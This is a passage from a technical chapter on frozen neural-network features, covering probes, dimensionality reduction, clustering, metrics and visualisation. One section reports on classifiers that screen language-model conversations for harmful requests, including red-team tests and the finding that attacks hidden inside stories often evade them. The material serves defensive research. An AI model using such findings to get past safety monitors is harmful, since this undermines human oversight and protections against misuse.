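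Current encoders, which are networks used mainly for their features, often learn without labels. One example is the largest version of DINOv3, which has 7 billion weights. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that linear classifiers on this model's frozen features averaged 93.0% accuracy over 12 datasets, including 99.7% on flowers, 95.0% on car models and 81.1% on scenes. AM-RADIOv2.5, a smaller model that learned by imitating several others, averaged 93.9%. DINOv3's developers released an ImageNet classifier only for the largest version. *CanViT* (2026) describes classifiers, trained on stored vectors, for five smaller versions. On a relabeled ImageNet test, each matched or exceeded the best accuracy the developers had reported for the same model.

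These datasets consist mostly of ordinary photographs, and frozen features can do much worse on other kinds of images. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a classifier could use frozen features to tell dividing cells from look-alikes in tumor tissue. The measure was AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random dividing cell higher than a random look-alike, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Features from a small DINOv3 reached 0.68, while those from six encoders trained on tissue images reached 0.81 to 0.85.

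### Reducing the dimensions first

A frozen vector contains much that a new task doesn't need, so it can help to shorten it before training the classifier. Principal component analysis, or PCA, keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most and ignores the labels. Linear discriminant analysis, or LDA, uses the labels to find directions w that maximize

(wᵀS_b w) / (wᵀS_w w)

S_b measures how far the class averages lie from the overall average, and S_w measures how much examples vary within their classes. Suppose two equally common classes have averages of −1 and 1 on one feature, with a variance of 0.25 within each class. A second feature has a variance of 9 but the same average in both classes. PCA would keep the second feature because its variance is larger, though it is useless here, while LDA would keep the first because it separates the classes. With C classes, LDA yields at most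 C − 1 directions, because the differences between the class averages and the overall average span at most C − 1 dimensions.

Kumar and colleagues tested LDA and eight other ways of reducing dimensions on frozen features from six networks. The table shows the accuracy of logistic regression for four of the networks, with the full vector and after LDA:

| Network | Vector length | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | CUB-200 (birds) |
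|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 62.9% → 67.0% | 59.8% → 64.3% | 62.9% → 57.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 72.1% → 72.3% | 74.1% → 75.0% | 64.5% → 57.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 78.8% → 78.8% | 81.6% → 81.7% | 75.7% → 73.6% |
| DINOv2 (small) | 384 | 80.7% → 82.4% | 78.3% → 79.7% | 87.7% → 85.6% |

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which contain everyday categories, LDA improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset. It also made the whole training step about seven to eight times faster on average. On the birds, the full vector gave higher accuracy with all six networks. Kumar and colleagues conclude that LDA suits broad categories but discards the subtle cues that distinguish similar species.

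The amount of data could also explain the difference. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have 500 training images per class, while the bird collection has only about 30. When the researchers reduced CIFAR-100 to 50 images per class, the full vector did better there too, by 3.0 points with ResNet-18 and 3.9 with ResNet-50. It was still ahead with both networks at 125 images per class. The researchers advise skipping LDA below about 50 images per class, but that threshold therefore seems too low, and the bird result doesn't show that similar classes are the problem. A test with several hundred photographs per species would separate the two explanations.

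LDA also does not let a linear classifier represent any new rules. If P is the matrix of LDA directions, then a rule v · (Pᵀz) on the shortened vector equals the rule (Pv) · z on the full one. The gain must come from making the classifier easier to fit with limited data, which stronger regularization might also do. Kumar and colleagues used the same regularization strength throughout, so tuning it separately for the full vector might have reduced LDA's advantage. With ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, PCA reached 64.5% without using the labels, slightly more than LDA, which suggests that most of the gain came from shortening the vector.

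Reducing the number of feature dimensions is therefore most promising when there are hundreds of examples per class or when speed matters. The validation set can show whether it helps on a particular task.

### When frozen features fall short

Fine-tuning worked much better than frozen features in a study of kidney scans. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes*, Liang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used an encoder trained to outline organs in about 9,200 abdominal CT scans. They averaged its features over each scan at five depths and trained a logistic regression at each depth to detect abnormal kidneys. The best one had an AUC of 0.605, only slightly better than the 0.544 from an untrained network. Full fine-tuning reached 0.840.

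The comparison exaggerates the benefit of fine-tuning. The network that reached 0.840 also received a map of kidney, tumor and cyst tissue as input. Without the map, fine-tuned networks averaged 0.71 on scans cropped to the kidneys and 0.63 on whole scans. Liang and colleagues don't state which input the frozen features came from. If they came from whole scans, fine-tuning added only about 0.02.

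The frozen features may have done so poorly for several reasons. Learning to outline organs may not have required the encoder to represent small lesions inside them. Averaging the features could also have diluted the evidence of a lesion, since the median lesion was 1.2 cm across and took up less than 1% of the volume of a typical kidney. The fine-tuned networks that detected abnormal kidneys averaged their features too, but fine-tuning can change the earlier layers so that a small lesion has a large effect on the average.

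The information may also be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot use, as in the raw inputs of exclusive-or. One way to check is to train a nonlinear classifier on the same vectors. For chest X-rays, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes one with about 2.1 million weights on top of frozen DINOv3 features. If such a classifier does much better than logistic regression, the vectors contained useful information that logistic regression could not use. If it doesn't, the information may be missing, or there may be too little data to learn to extract it.

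Fine-tuning also helped in the study of dividing cells, even with very little data. Ammeling and colleagues compared frozen features with LoRA using 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of their training data, and LoRA did significantly better overall at every size. In the larger of their two datasets, 0.1% is about 50 labeled cells. With all the data, a ResNet-50 initialized with ImageNet weights and trained end to end reached 0.87, better than any of the frozen encoders.

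The difference was greatest on tumor types absent from the training data, where the frozen tissue encoders had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.66 and the best LoRA model reached 0.88. But LoRA training also used randomly recolored, blurred and rotated images, while the frozen features came only from unaltered ones. The tumor types differed in their scanners as well as their tissue, so training on recolored images could have helped considerably by itself. Adding frozen features from altered copies of the images would have made the comparison fairer.

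### Inheriting spurious cues

A classifier on frozen features can also rely on the wrong thing, sometimes because of the encoder. For example, Radhakrishnan and colleagues' network for classifying trucks and planes relied on a star added to the images. Its features may contain little about wheels or wings, and a new classifier can't recover information the network discarded.

An encoder that retains many details can cause the opposite problem, because the new labels may correlate with one of them. Suppose most X-rays of sick patients come from one hospital and most X-rays of healthy patients from another. If the hospitals use different scanners and the features reflect scanner type, logistic regression can separate the groups without using any sign of disease. The penalty on large weights can make this worse, because a faint sign of disease needs a larger weight than a cue that separates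 the groups widely.

Test images from the same two hospitals would not reveal the mistake. Testing on images from a third hospital might reveal it, and so might comparing sick and healthy patients within each hospital. Fine-tuning on the same images isn't a reliable remedy, because it can strengthen the misleading feature.

### Detecting harmful requests from a model's own features

Companies that offer language models often check conversations for dangerous requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. A separate language model can do this, but running it adds to the cost of every conversation. A small classifier can instead reuse the feature vectors that the main model has already computed for the same text.

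Anthropic published an early test of this idea in 2025. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained linear classifiers on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. Averaging the features over all tokens worked badly, because a dangerous passage can be a small part of a long prompt. They got better results by scoring each token, computing a moving average and taking its highest value:

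Eₜ = 0.5·sₜ + 0.5·Eₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the score of token t. If 10 consecutive tokens out of 1,000 score 1 and the others score 0, the ordinary average is 0.01, while the moving average peaks at 0.999.

This classifier performed about as well as a separate language model that takes 2% as much compute to run as the main one, while adding almost no compute. Retraining only the last layer of a copy of the main model worked better, matching a separate model that takes 25% as much compute as the main one. Using either method to screen prompts and pass only suspicious ones to the most compute-intensive classifier cut total compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. However, no one had yet tried to attack these classifiers directly.

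Anthropic's next version did face such attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined features from all layers in a linear classifier. They estimate that for a model with 27 billion weights, this classifier needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion weights. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the linear classifier passed about 5.5% of conversations to a separate language model to check. The system used both scores to decide whether to refuse, and did so in 0.05% of cases. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on some 198,000 attempts to get around the system and found one serious weakness.

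Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation, down from 23.7% for the original system, and compares the new system's refusal rate with the original's 0.38%. The improvement in refusals is less clear-cut, because in the paper's comparison table the researchers' version of the older system refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and a two-stage system without the linear classifier refused 0.036%. The main advantages of reusing the features were therefore less computation and better resistance to attacks.

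Google also uses such classifiers in its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on a set that included very long prompts, often with hundreds of thousands of tokens. The total error in the last column also covers other tests, and weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

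| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long prompts | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Nonlinear, highest average in a short window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Taking the highest value kept evidence from being diluted but made false alarms more likely in longer texts. The nonlinear classifier performed nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Letting Flash decide the 8% of cases where the small classifier was least certain gave a lower error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. When Kramár and colleagues hid attacks inside stories, the nonlinear classifier still missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

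*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) describes a small classifier that outperformed language models reading the text. The classifier is a recurrent network, which carries information from token to token, trained on the features of the language model Beam. It has about 350,000 parameters and learned from more than a million labeled passages. When both systems were set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data, the classifier detected 93.1% of harmful passages and the language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%.

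Part of this lead probably comes from specialized training, which Kimi K3 didn't have. On single requests from another benchmark, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the small classifier when false alarms had to be rare. With 64 simultaneous users, the classifier reduced Beam's output speed by 4.8% when the two shared a graphics processor, and by 0.6% when the classifier had its own.

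## Clustering inputs by their features

Clustering frozen features doesn't require labeled examples, unlike training a classifier on them, so it is useful for a collection of images or recordings that nobody has labeled yet. But the groups it finds may not match the categories a person has in mind, even when a linear classifier could easily separate those categories.

### K-means step by step

K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, works as follows:

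1. Choose the number of clusters k and place k centers, for example on k randomly picked feature vectors.
2. Assign each vector to the nearest center.
3. Move each center to the average of its vectors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no assignment changes.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase the squared error

E = Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − cᵢ‖²

where hᵢ is the feature vector of input i and cᵢ is the center of its cluster. The algorithm therefore always stops, but not always at the best solution. The exclusive-or network has the feature vectors (0,0), (1,0), (1,0) and (2,1). With k = 2 and starting centers at (0,0) and (2,1), both copies of (1,0) join (0,0), and the error ends at 0.67. With starting centers at (0,0) and (1,0), the vector (2,1) joins the two copies of (1,0) instead, and the algorithm stops with an error of 1.33. People usually run k-means from several starting points and keep the result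 with the lowest error.

Even the best k-means result is wrong for exclusive-or, because it isolates (2,1), which belongs in the same class as (0,0). Grouping the vectors by their correct classes gives an error of 2.5, only slightly below the 2.75 for a single cluster. Yet the linear readout h₁ − 2·h₂ separates the classes perfectly. A linear classifier can use only the direction that distinguishes the classes, while k-means weights all directions equally, and (0,0) and (2,1) are the two vectors farthest apart. K-means would find the classes if it were run on the readout values 0, 1, 1 and 0, but finding that readout required labels.

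### Distances and normalization

K-means relies only on distances, which mean little between raw images. Saha, Krotov and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Clustering with Associative Memories*, point out that similar and dissimilar pairs also become harder to tell apart as the number of dimensions grows. A squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between entries. If the entries vary independently, the average of this sum grows in proportion to their number n, but its spread grows only as √n. With 100 times as many entries, the relative differences between distances are only a tenth as large.

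Feature vectors have fewer entries than pixel vectors and are more meaningful, but rescaling a single neuron can change the clusters. One remedy is to standardize each entry, as for logistic regression. Another is to scale every vector to length 1, which makes the squared distance between two vectors equal to 2 − 2·cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. K-means then groups vectors by direction alone. This can leave very little distance between the vectors if they all point in nearly the same direction. Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues found average cosines of 0.92 to 0.99 for one model of internet traffic in *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025). At 0.99, the average squared distance is 0.02.

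Whitening goes further and gives the data equal variance in every direction, which amplifies both weak signals and noise. None of these methods fixes the exclusive-or example. Isolating (2,1) has a lower error than the correct grouping no matter how h₁ and h₂ are separately scaled. After whitening, isolating (2,1), isolating (0,0) and the correct grouping all have the same error.

### Scoring clusters against labels

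If a dataset has labels, researchers can hide them during clustering and then use them to score the result. To compute clustering accuracy, they match each cluster to at most one label, choosing the matching that gets the most examples right. The accuracy is the share of examples whose label is the one matched to their cluster.

Normalized mutual information, or NMI, measures how much the clusters reveal about the labels:

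NMI = 2·I(Y; C) / (H(Y) + H(C))

Y is the label and C is the cluster. The entropy H measures the uncertainty about each, and the mutual information I measures how much knowing the cluster reduces the uncertainty about the label. NMI is 0 if labels and clusters are independent and 1 if they match perfectly. Some researchers divide I by the square root of H(Y)·H(C) instead, which gives slightly different values.

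The adjusted Rand index, or ARI, counts pairs of examples:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a label. E is the value of S expected by chance for groups of the same sizes. M is the average of the number of pairs that share a cluster and the number that share a label. For the k-means solution to exclusive-or, three of the six pairs share a cluster, two share a label and one shares both, so S is 1. E is also 3 × 2/6 = 1, so the ARI is 0.

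The silhouette score requires no labels. For each example, let a be its average distance to the other examples in its cluster and b its average distance to the examples in the nearest other cluster. The example's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), or 0 if it is alone in its cluster, and the silhouette score is the average over all examples. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that examples tend to lie closer to another cluster than to their own.

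| Grouping of the exclusive-or features | Squared error | Accuracy | NMI | ARI | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) alone, the rest together | 0.67 | 75% | 0.34 | 0 | 0.46 |
| The two correct classes | 2.5 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Three groups: (0,0), both (1,0), (2,1) | 0 | 75% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

An accuracy of 75% is misleadingly high for a grouping whose ARI is no better than chance. The three-group solution also has an accuracy of 75%, although none of its groups mixes the two classes, because only one cluster can be matched to each label and the points in the leftover cluster count as errors.

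### Training features and clusters together

Instead of accepting the distances in a frozen feature space, deep clustering trains the network so that its features form clusters. Xie, Girshick and Farhadi (2015), in *Unsupervised Deep Embedding for Clustering Analysis*, introduced an influential method called Deep Embedded Clustering, or DEC. It starts with an autoencoder that compresses each input to 10 numbers, and k-means on these vectors supplies the first centers μⱼ. DEC then gives input i, with feature vector zᵢ, a partial membership in each cluster j:

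qᵢⱼ ∝ 1/(1 + ‖zᵢ − μⱼ‖²)

The memberships of each input sum to 1. DEC also computes sharper target values,

pᵢⱼ ∝ qᵢⱼ²/fⱼ

where fⱼ is the sum of all memberships in cluster j, and dividing by it keeps large clusters from dominating. With two equally large clusters, memberships of 0.8 and 0.2 become targets of 0.94 and 0.06, while 0.5 and 0.5 stay the same. Backpropagation then adjusts both the encoder and the centers to bring q closer to p. The network is learning from its own confident guesses, so a confident mistake can also become more firmly established.

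On MNIST, k-means had an accuracy of 53.5% on the raw pixels. DEC reached 79.8% with the encoder frozen after the autoencoder stage and 84.3% with joint training. On a large set of news stories, the corresponding accuracies were 53.3%, 69.6% and 75.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using learned features, even without joint training. Xie and colleagues reported the best of several settings for each method, and picking the best by accuracy requires labels. DEC is still in use. *Unsupervised Deep Learning Method for Clustering KAGRA O3GK Transient Noise Data* (2026) applies it to short bursts of noise in KAGRA, a gravitational-wave detector in Japan.

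A network trained only to make its clusters tight could give every input the same vector, which reduces the k-means error to zero. Many methods prevent this by keeping the decoder and minimizing

L = L_reconstruction + γ·L_clustering

The first term rules out collapse, because the network cannot reproduce different inputs from the same feature vector. But Saha and colleagues note that the two terms are hard to balance, because one measures distances between inputs and the other measures distances between feature vectors. For example, halving all the feature vectors and doubling the weights applied to them would cut the clustering term to a quarter without improving the clusters.

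*Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepCluster, a method that uses clusters to learn features. It runs k-means on the features of all the training images, treats the cluster numbers as labels, trains the network to predict them, and repeats this after every pass over the data. DeepCluster works because even an untrained convolutional network produces somewhat useful features. A classifier on the last convolutional layer of such a network reached 12% accuracy on ImageNet, where chance is 0.1%.

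DeepCluster avoids collapse by splitting a non-empty cluster whenever another becomes empty, and by sampling training images evenly across clusters. The clusters became more similar to the ImageNet classes during training, but the normalized mutual information between one round's clusters and the next stayed below 0.8, so many images kept changing clusters. *Unsupervised Pre-Training of Image Features on Non-Curated Data* (2019) describes these shifting targets as a source of instability in such methods.

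### Deep clustering against k-means

The largest recent comparison is *CLUBench* (Xiao, Ding and colleagues, May 2026), which covers 24 algorithms, 10 of them deep, on 131 datasets, with 178,815 experiments. On average, the deep methods did not significantly outperform the best conventional ones. With default settings, average accuracy was 59.3% for k-means, 58.8% for spectral clustering and 56.0% for DEC, the best of the deep methods by this measure. Spectral clustering links each example to similar ones and looks for groups with few links between them, so it can find clusters that aren't round.

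With the best settings for each dataset, spectral clustering reached 68.8%, k-means 63.6% and the best deep method, EDESC, 62.2%. Someone clustering unlabeled data couldn't choose settings this way, so the default results are more realistic. Most of the datasets are tables of measurements, where distances between the raw values may already be meaningful, so the overall average is weak evidence about how the methods compare on images and text.

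Xiao and colleagues tested those separately, using features from pretrained networks. The table shows clustering accuracy on five image collections. CIFAR-20 merges the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20, and the last two columns show results on subsets of ImageNet. LFSS and DCBoost are deep methods from 2025, and their results on the original images come from the papers that introduced them.

| Method | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-Dogs |
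|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means on CLIP features | 98.0% | 86.6% | 52.2% | 99.0% | 51.4% |
| Spectral clustering on CLIP features | 98.5% | 85.4% | 46.4% | 99.4% | 51.6% |
| LFSS on CLIP features | 97.8% | 91.4% | 54.1% | 98.9% | 46.1% |
| LFSS on the original images | 86.1% | 93.4% | 58.7% | 93.2% | 69.1% |
| DCBoost on the original images | 93.6% | 96.0% | 63.9% | 97.1% | 79.7% |

Simple algorithms on good features are hard to beat on STL-10 and ImageNet-10, and they take far less computation than deep methods. Deep methods still lead on the other three collections, by a wide margin for dog breeds. Li, Jiu and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Clustering-Friendly Image Representations via Fusion of Global Semantic and Local Relational Embeddings*. CLIP captures the overall content of an image, while breeds may differ in details such as the position of the ears relative to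 the head. Their method adds features describing how neighboring patches relate.

For text, the choice of features mattered more than the choice of algorithm. These are average ARI values over five collections:

| Algorithm | BERT features | Llama 3 features | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.075 | 0.362 | 0.585 |
| Spectral clustering | 0.210 | 0.446 | 0.592 |
| DEC | 0.084 | 0.245 | 0.483 |
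| EDESC | 0.147 | 0.432 | 0.618 |

EDESC comes first on the OpenAI embeddings here, but spectral clustering has the higher average accuracy on them, 80.4% against 79.8%.

Xiao and colleagues warn that pretrained features may already encode the categories that clustering is meant to find. The benchmark also uses ResNets trained on human-supplied ImageNet labels, so k-means on their features may just recover those labels on ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-Dogs. CLIP learned from captions, which often name the object in the picture. High scores on familiar categories are therefore weak evidence that the same approach would discover new ones.

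### When clusters follow something else

Clusters of underwater ship recordings can form around the wrong property. In *Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings*, Hummel, Bhulai and colleagues (2026) took frozen features from 16 audio models trained on speech, birdsong, whale calls and other sounds, and ran k-means with one cluster per type of ship. The best normalized mutual information (NMI) between clusters and ship types was 0.39 on ShipsEar, a Spanish dataset, and 0.18 on DeepShip, recorded near Vancouver. Yet the best linear probes identified the type of ship with 78.0% accuracy on ShipsEar and 65.4% on DeepShip, compared with 48.6% and 56.4% for a linear classifier on simple sound spectra.

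The clusters mostly followed individual recordings, each with its own background noise and conditions. With features from the model BEATS and one cluster per recording, the NMI between clusters and recordings was 0.66 on ShipsEar and 0.62 on DeepShip, up from 0.22 and 0.13 for ship types. Part of this increase is an artifact, since NMI tends to rise with the number of clusters even for random groups, and DeepShip had 237 recordings but only four ship types. But Hummel and colleagues also tested how well similarity between vectors identified sounds from the same ship type or recording, which doesn't depend on the number of clusters. The AUC on ShipsEar was 0.72 for ship types and 0.93 for recordings.

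The researchers then clustered the outputs of the trained linear probe instead of the full vectors. The NMI with ship types rose to 0.42 and 0.36, while clustering vectors shortened by PCA gave only 0.27 and 0.14. As with the exclusive-or readout, training the probe on labels had isolated the few directions that mattered and discarded the rest.

Beltiukov and colleagues found a similar mismatch in internet traffic. They used features from four models on two datasets to compute silhouette scores for the correct labels, such as the app or type of attack that produced the traffic. Seven of the eight scores were negative, and the lowest was −0.50. They suggest that frozen features might not contain enough information for these tasks.

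Negative scores alone don't support that conclusion. In the exclusive-or network, (0,0) and (2,1) have silhouettes of −0.55 and −0.37 under the correct labels, although a linear readout makes no mistakes. One of the traffic researchers' results is also evidence against it. For the model and dataset with the score of −0.50, removing the correlations between the features raised a linear classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by 0.35. Removing correlations adds no information, so the features must already have contained much of what the classifier needed.

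### Probes and clusters across layers

The gap between separability and clustering also changes with depth. Doimo compared linear probes with density-based clustering on 90,000 images from 300 ImageNet classes. Density-based clustering finds regions where vectors are dense and counts two regions as separate clusters only if the vectors between them are sufficiently sparse. A linear probe doesn't need a sparse region between classes and can draw a boundary through the middle of an evenly filled cloud if the labels differ on the two sides.

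In ResNet152, probe accuracy rose almost steadily through the network, while the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between clusters and classes stayed near zero until the last few layers. Images of the same class became neighbors before they formed distinct clusters. At layer 148, about half of an image's 30 nearest neighbors belonged to its class, but the ARI was only 0.12. By layer 151, about 70% of the neighbors belonged to its class, and the ARI was about 0.4. In a vision transformer, clusters began to form several blocks before probe accuracy leveled off.

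The difference was greatest in iGPT. Around layer 20, about 35% of an image's nearest neighbors belonged to its class, far above chance for 300 classes, but the ARI was essentially zero in every layer. Nearest-neighbor search would work fairly well on these features, even though clustering fails to recover the classes. A layer that works well for a probe may therefore be too early for clustering.

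### Choosing the number of clusters

K-means needs the number of clusters in advance, and the squared error can't determine it because adding clusters never raises the lowest possible error. For the exclusive-or features, that error falls from 2.75 with one cluster to 0.67 with two and 0 with three. One alternative is to choose the number with the highest silhouette score, which is three here by a narrow margin. The three clusters correspond to zero, one and two inputs equal to 1. This is a sensible way to group the data, but it doesn't match the grouping given by the network's labels.

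The silhouette can also fail badly on frozen features. In *CAESAR*, Bacry, Devaux and Jardin (2026) used it to choose among groupings of news articles on four topics, all produced by the same algorithm. The chosen grouping had an accuracy of 4.5%, while the one whose number of clusters was closest to four reached 58.5%. They then trained a small network on top of the frozen features to pull together vectors that were among each other's nearest neighbors and push the others apart. With the new features, the silhouette led to about five clusters and an accuracy of 78.3%. Without the pushing apart, the features collapsed, and the average NMI over four datasets was 2.4 out of 100, compared with 71.9 for the full method.

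This approach strengthens whatever neighborhoods the frozen features already have. On ship noise, it might produce very clean clusters of recordings. Bacry and colleagues also observe that a wrong number of clusters lowers accuracy more than it lowers NMI. Finding 8 clusters in a dataset with 10 equally common classes limits accuracy to 80%, however good the clusters are.

Density-based clustering finds the number of clusters from the data, but the clusters can match the classes poorly even when their number is plausible. In Doimo's experiments, the output of the convolutional network VGG19 had 280 clusters for 300 classes, but about 57,000 of the 90,000 images were mostly in large clusters that mixed several classes. Although the vision transformer had 605 clusters, about twice the number of classes, they matched the classes better, with an ARI of 0.55 compared with 0.33 for VGG19.

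The best number of clusters also depends on the purpose. The same photographs can reasonably form two groups (animals and objects) or hundreds (species and types of object). Caron and colleagues got their best features with 10,000 clusters, although ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

### Two-dimensional maps

People often look for clusters by plotting feature vectors in two dimensions. The simplest way is to use the first two principal components, but these can miss the distinction that matters. Reducing the exclusive-or features to their first principal component keeps 93% of the variance, but the four inputs then lie at 0, 0.87, 0.87 and 2.23 on a line, and no single cut separates the classes.

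A popular alternative is t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008. It works in three steps:

1. It converts the distances between feature vectors into similarities pᵢⱼ, using a bell curve around each vector. It adjusts the width of each curve so that roughly the same number of neighbors count for every vector. The user sets this number, called the perplexity.
2. It places the points on the map and computes their similarities qᵢⱼ, which are proportional to 1/(1 + squared distance).
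3. It moves the points to reduce Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

DEC borrowed its membership formula and its error measure from t-SNE. The error is large when close neighbors in the feature space end up far apart on the map, but it depends much less on the distances between groups that are far apart. t-SNE's adjustable widths also make tight and loose groups look similar in size. A group's size on the map and its distance from other groups therefore mean little.

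A t-SNE map can show groups that aren't in the data. Even when the data has no clusters, every vector has nearest neighbors by chance, and at low perplexity the map may pull them into separate clumps. It can also hide real groups, for example by merging small ones when the perplexity is much larger than their size. Some arrangements don't fit on a plane. For example, the ten class averages of a fully collapsed classifier are all equally far apart, but at most three points on a plane can be. UMAP, another common method, also pulls neighbors together and pushes other points apart, so its maps call for similar caution.

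A map is more useful for suggesting a hypothesis than for testing one. Hummel and colleagues noticed on a t-SNE map that the background noise in ShipsEar formed three clusters, matching the number of background recordings in the test set. They then tested the idea on the full feature vectors. The maps in *CAESAR* show the four news topics overlapping before training and well separated afterwards. But a network trained to pull neighbors together tends to produce tidy clusters on a map of neighbors, whether or not they match the topics, so the scores against the true labels are better evidence. Without labels, one can repeat the map with different perplexities and random starting positions, and compare it with a map of random vectors that have the same variances and correlations.

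## What a successful probe does and does not show

A linear probe with high accuracy shows that some weighted sum of the features predicts a property of the input. It does not show that the property accounts for much of the variation in the features, or that the network uses the property to compute its output, though people often draw both conclusions.

Suppose the exclusive-or network gets a third hidden neuron, h₃ = c·x₁, with a readout weight of zero, so that h₃ has no effect on the output. A probe can now distinguish (0,1) from (1,0), which was impossible with the original two features. The new neuron accounts for about 0.004% of the features' total variance over the four inputs when c = 0.01, and more than 99.9% when c = 100. An unpenalized probe is perfect in both cases, so its success does not show that the network uses h₃.

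### Random features

A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In a layer with random weights, each neuron computes a different nonlinear function of the input. One of these functions is rarely useful alone, but a weighted sum of thousands can approximate almost any smooth function. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) used this idea to speed up kernel methods.

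The argument starts from targets that are a weighted average over all possible random features:

z(x) = E_ω[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)]

Here z is the property to predict, ψ_ω is the feature with random weights ω, and β(ω) is how much that feature counts. A layer with d random neurons contains a sample of these features, so

z(x) ≈ (1/d) Σᵢ β(ωᵢ) ψ_ωᵢ(x)

The right-hand side is a linear readout of the layer. As in an opinion poll, the error shrinks as the sample grows. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a number of features that is always enough. For k properties, a linear readout with a mean squared error of at most ε exists with probability at least 1 − δ if

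d ≥ kK²R²/(εδ)

K is a limit on the size of each feature, and R measures how complicated the properties are in terms of these features. For one property with K = 1 and R = 2, 8,000 features are enough for an error of 0.01 with a probability of 95%. R can be enormous for a complicated property, so the theorem is of little use for predicting what a layer of ordinary width can do.

In practice, random features give low accuracy on hard tasks, even when there are many of them. *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (2022) found that a linear classifier on ImageNet reached 3.4% accuracy with about 150,000 raw pixel values and 10.3% with 4,096 random features. Increasing the number of random features to 31,568 raised accuracy only to 12.2%. Random features could therefore plausibly explain a successful probe when the property is simple, such as the position of a large object,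 but not when it is the breed of a dog.

### How much of the geometry a property occupies

Kutluozen and colleagues proposed three tests of whether a set of properties dominates the features or is merely readable from them. The tests use R², the share of a quantity's variance that a prediction accounts for. An ordinary probe predicts the properties from the features, which gives the forward R².

**Reverse predictivity** runs the regression the other way and predicts the whole feature vector f from the properties z:

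R²_rev = 1 − E‖f − f̂(z)‖² / E‖f − f̄‖²

Here f̂(z) is the best linear prediction and f̄ is the average feature vector. Suppose a vector has 100 uncorrelated entries with equal variance, and two of them are the properties of interest. The forward R² is 1, because a probe can copy those two entries, but the reverse R² is 0.02. The reverse R² has a maximum, because r properties can account for no more variance than the top r principal components do. Dividing by this maximum makes networks easier to compare.

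**Spectral concentration** measures how closely the properties align with the top r principal components. It rescales these components to equal variance, then averages the share of each one's variance that a linear function of the properties explains.

**Transfer across visual styles** tests whether a probe trained on pictures in one style can read the same properties from pictures in another. A probe that relies on details of the first style should fail.

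The researchers first tried the tests in a simulation with two properties, each a random number between −1 and 1. A fixed random transformation turned the pair into 256 numbers, and a small ReLU network learned to recover the pair through a linear readout. With 1,024 neurons per layer, the forward R² was 1.000 both with and without weight decay, but the reverse R² was 0.9935 with it and 0.7841 without. Weight decay probably raises the reverse R² because reading a property from a direction with little variance takes large readout weights, which it penalizes.

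Untrained networks also reached a forward R² of nearly 1 once they had about 100 neurons per layer, but their reverse R² leveled off near 0.2. Spectral concentration was less decisive because it rose with width in untrained networks, reaching 0.71 at 1,024 neurons. Transfer, which in the simulation meant training on small values and testing on large ones, also did a poor job of distinguishing trained from untrained networks when they were wide.

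### Results for pretrained vision models

To test real encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Wild West. Four people and two animals had the same range of positions in both styles, which gave 12 properties to recover. Each cell in the table lists the result for the pretrained model, then the result for an untrained model of the same design. The last column shows the correlation between predicted and true positions when the probe is trained on one style and tested on the other.

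| Encoder | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
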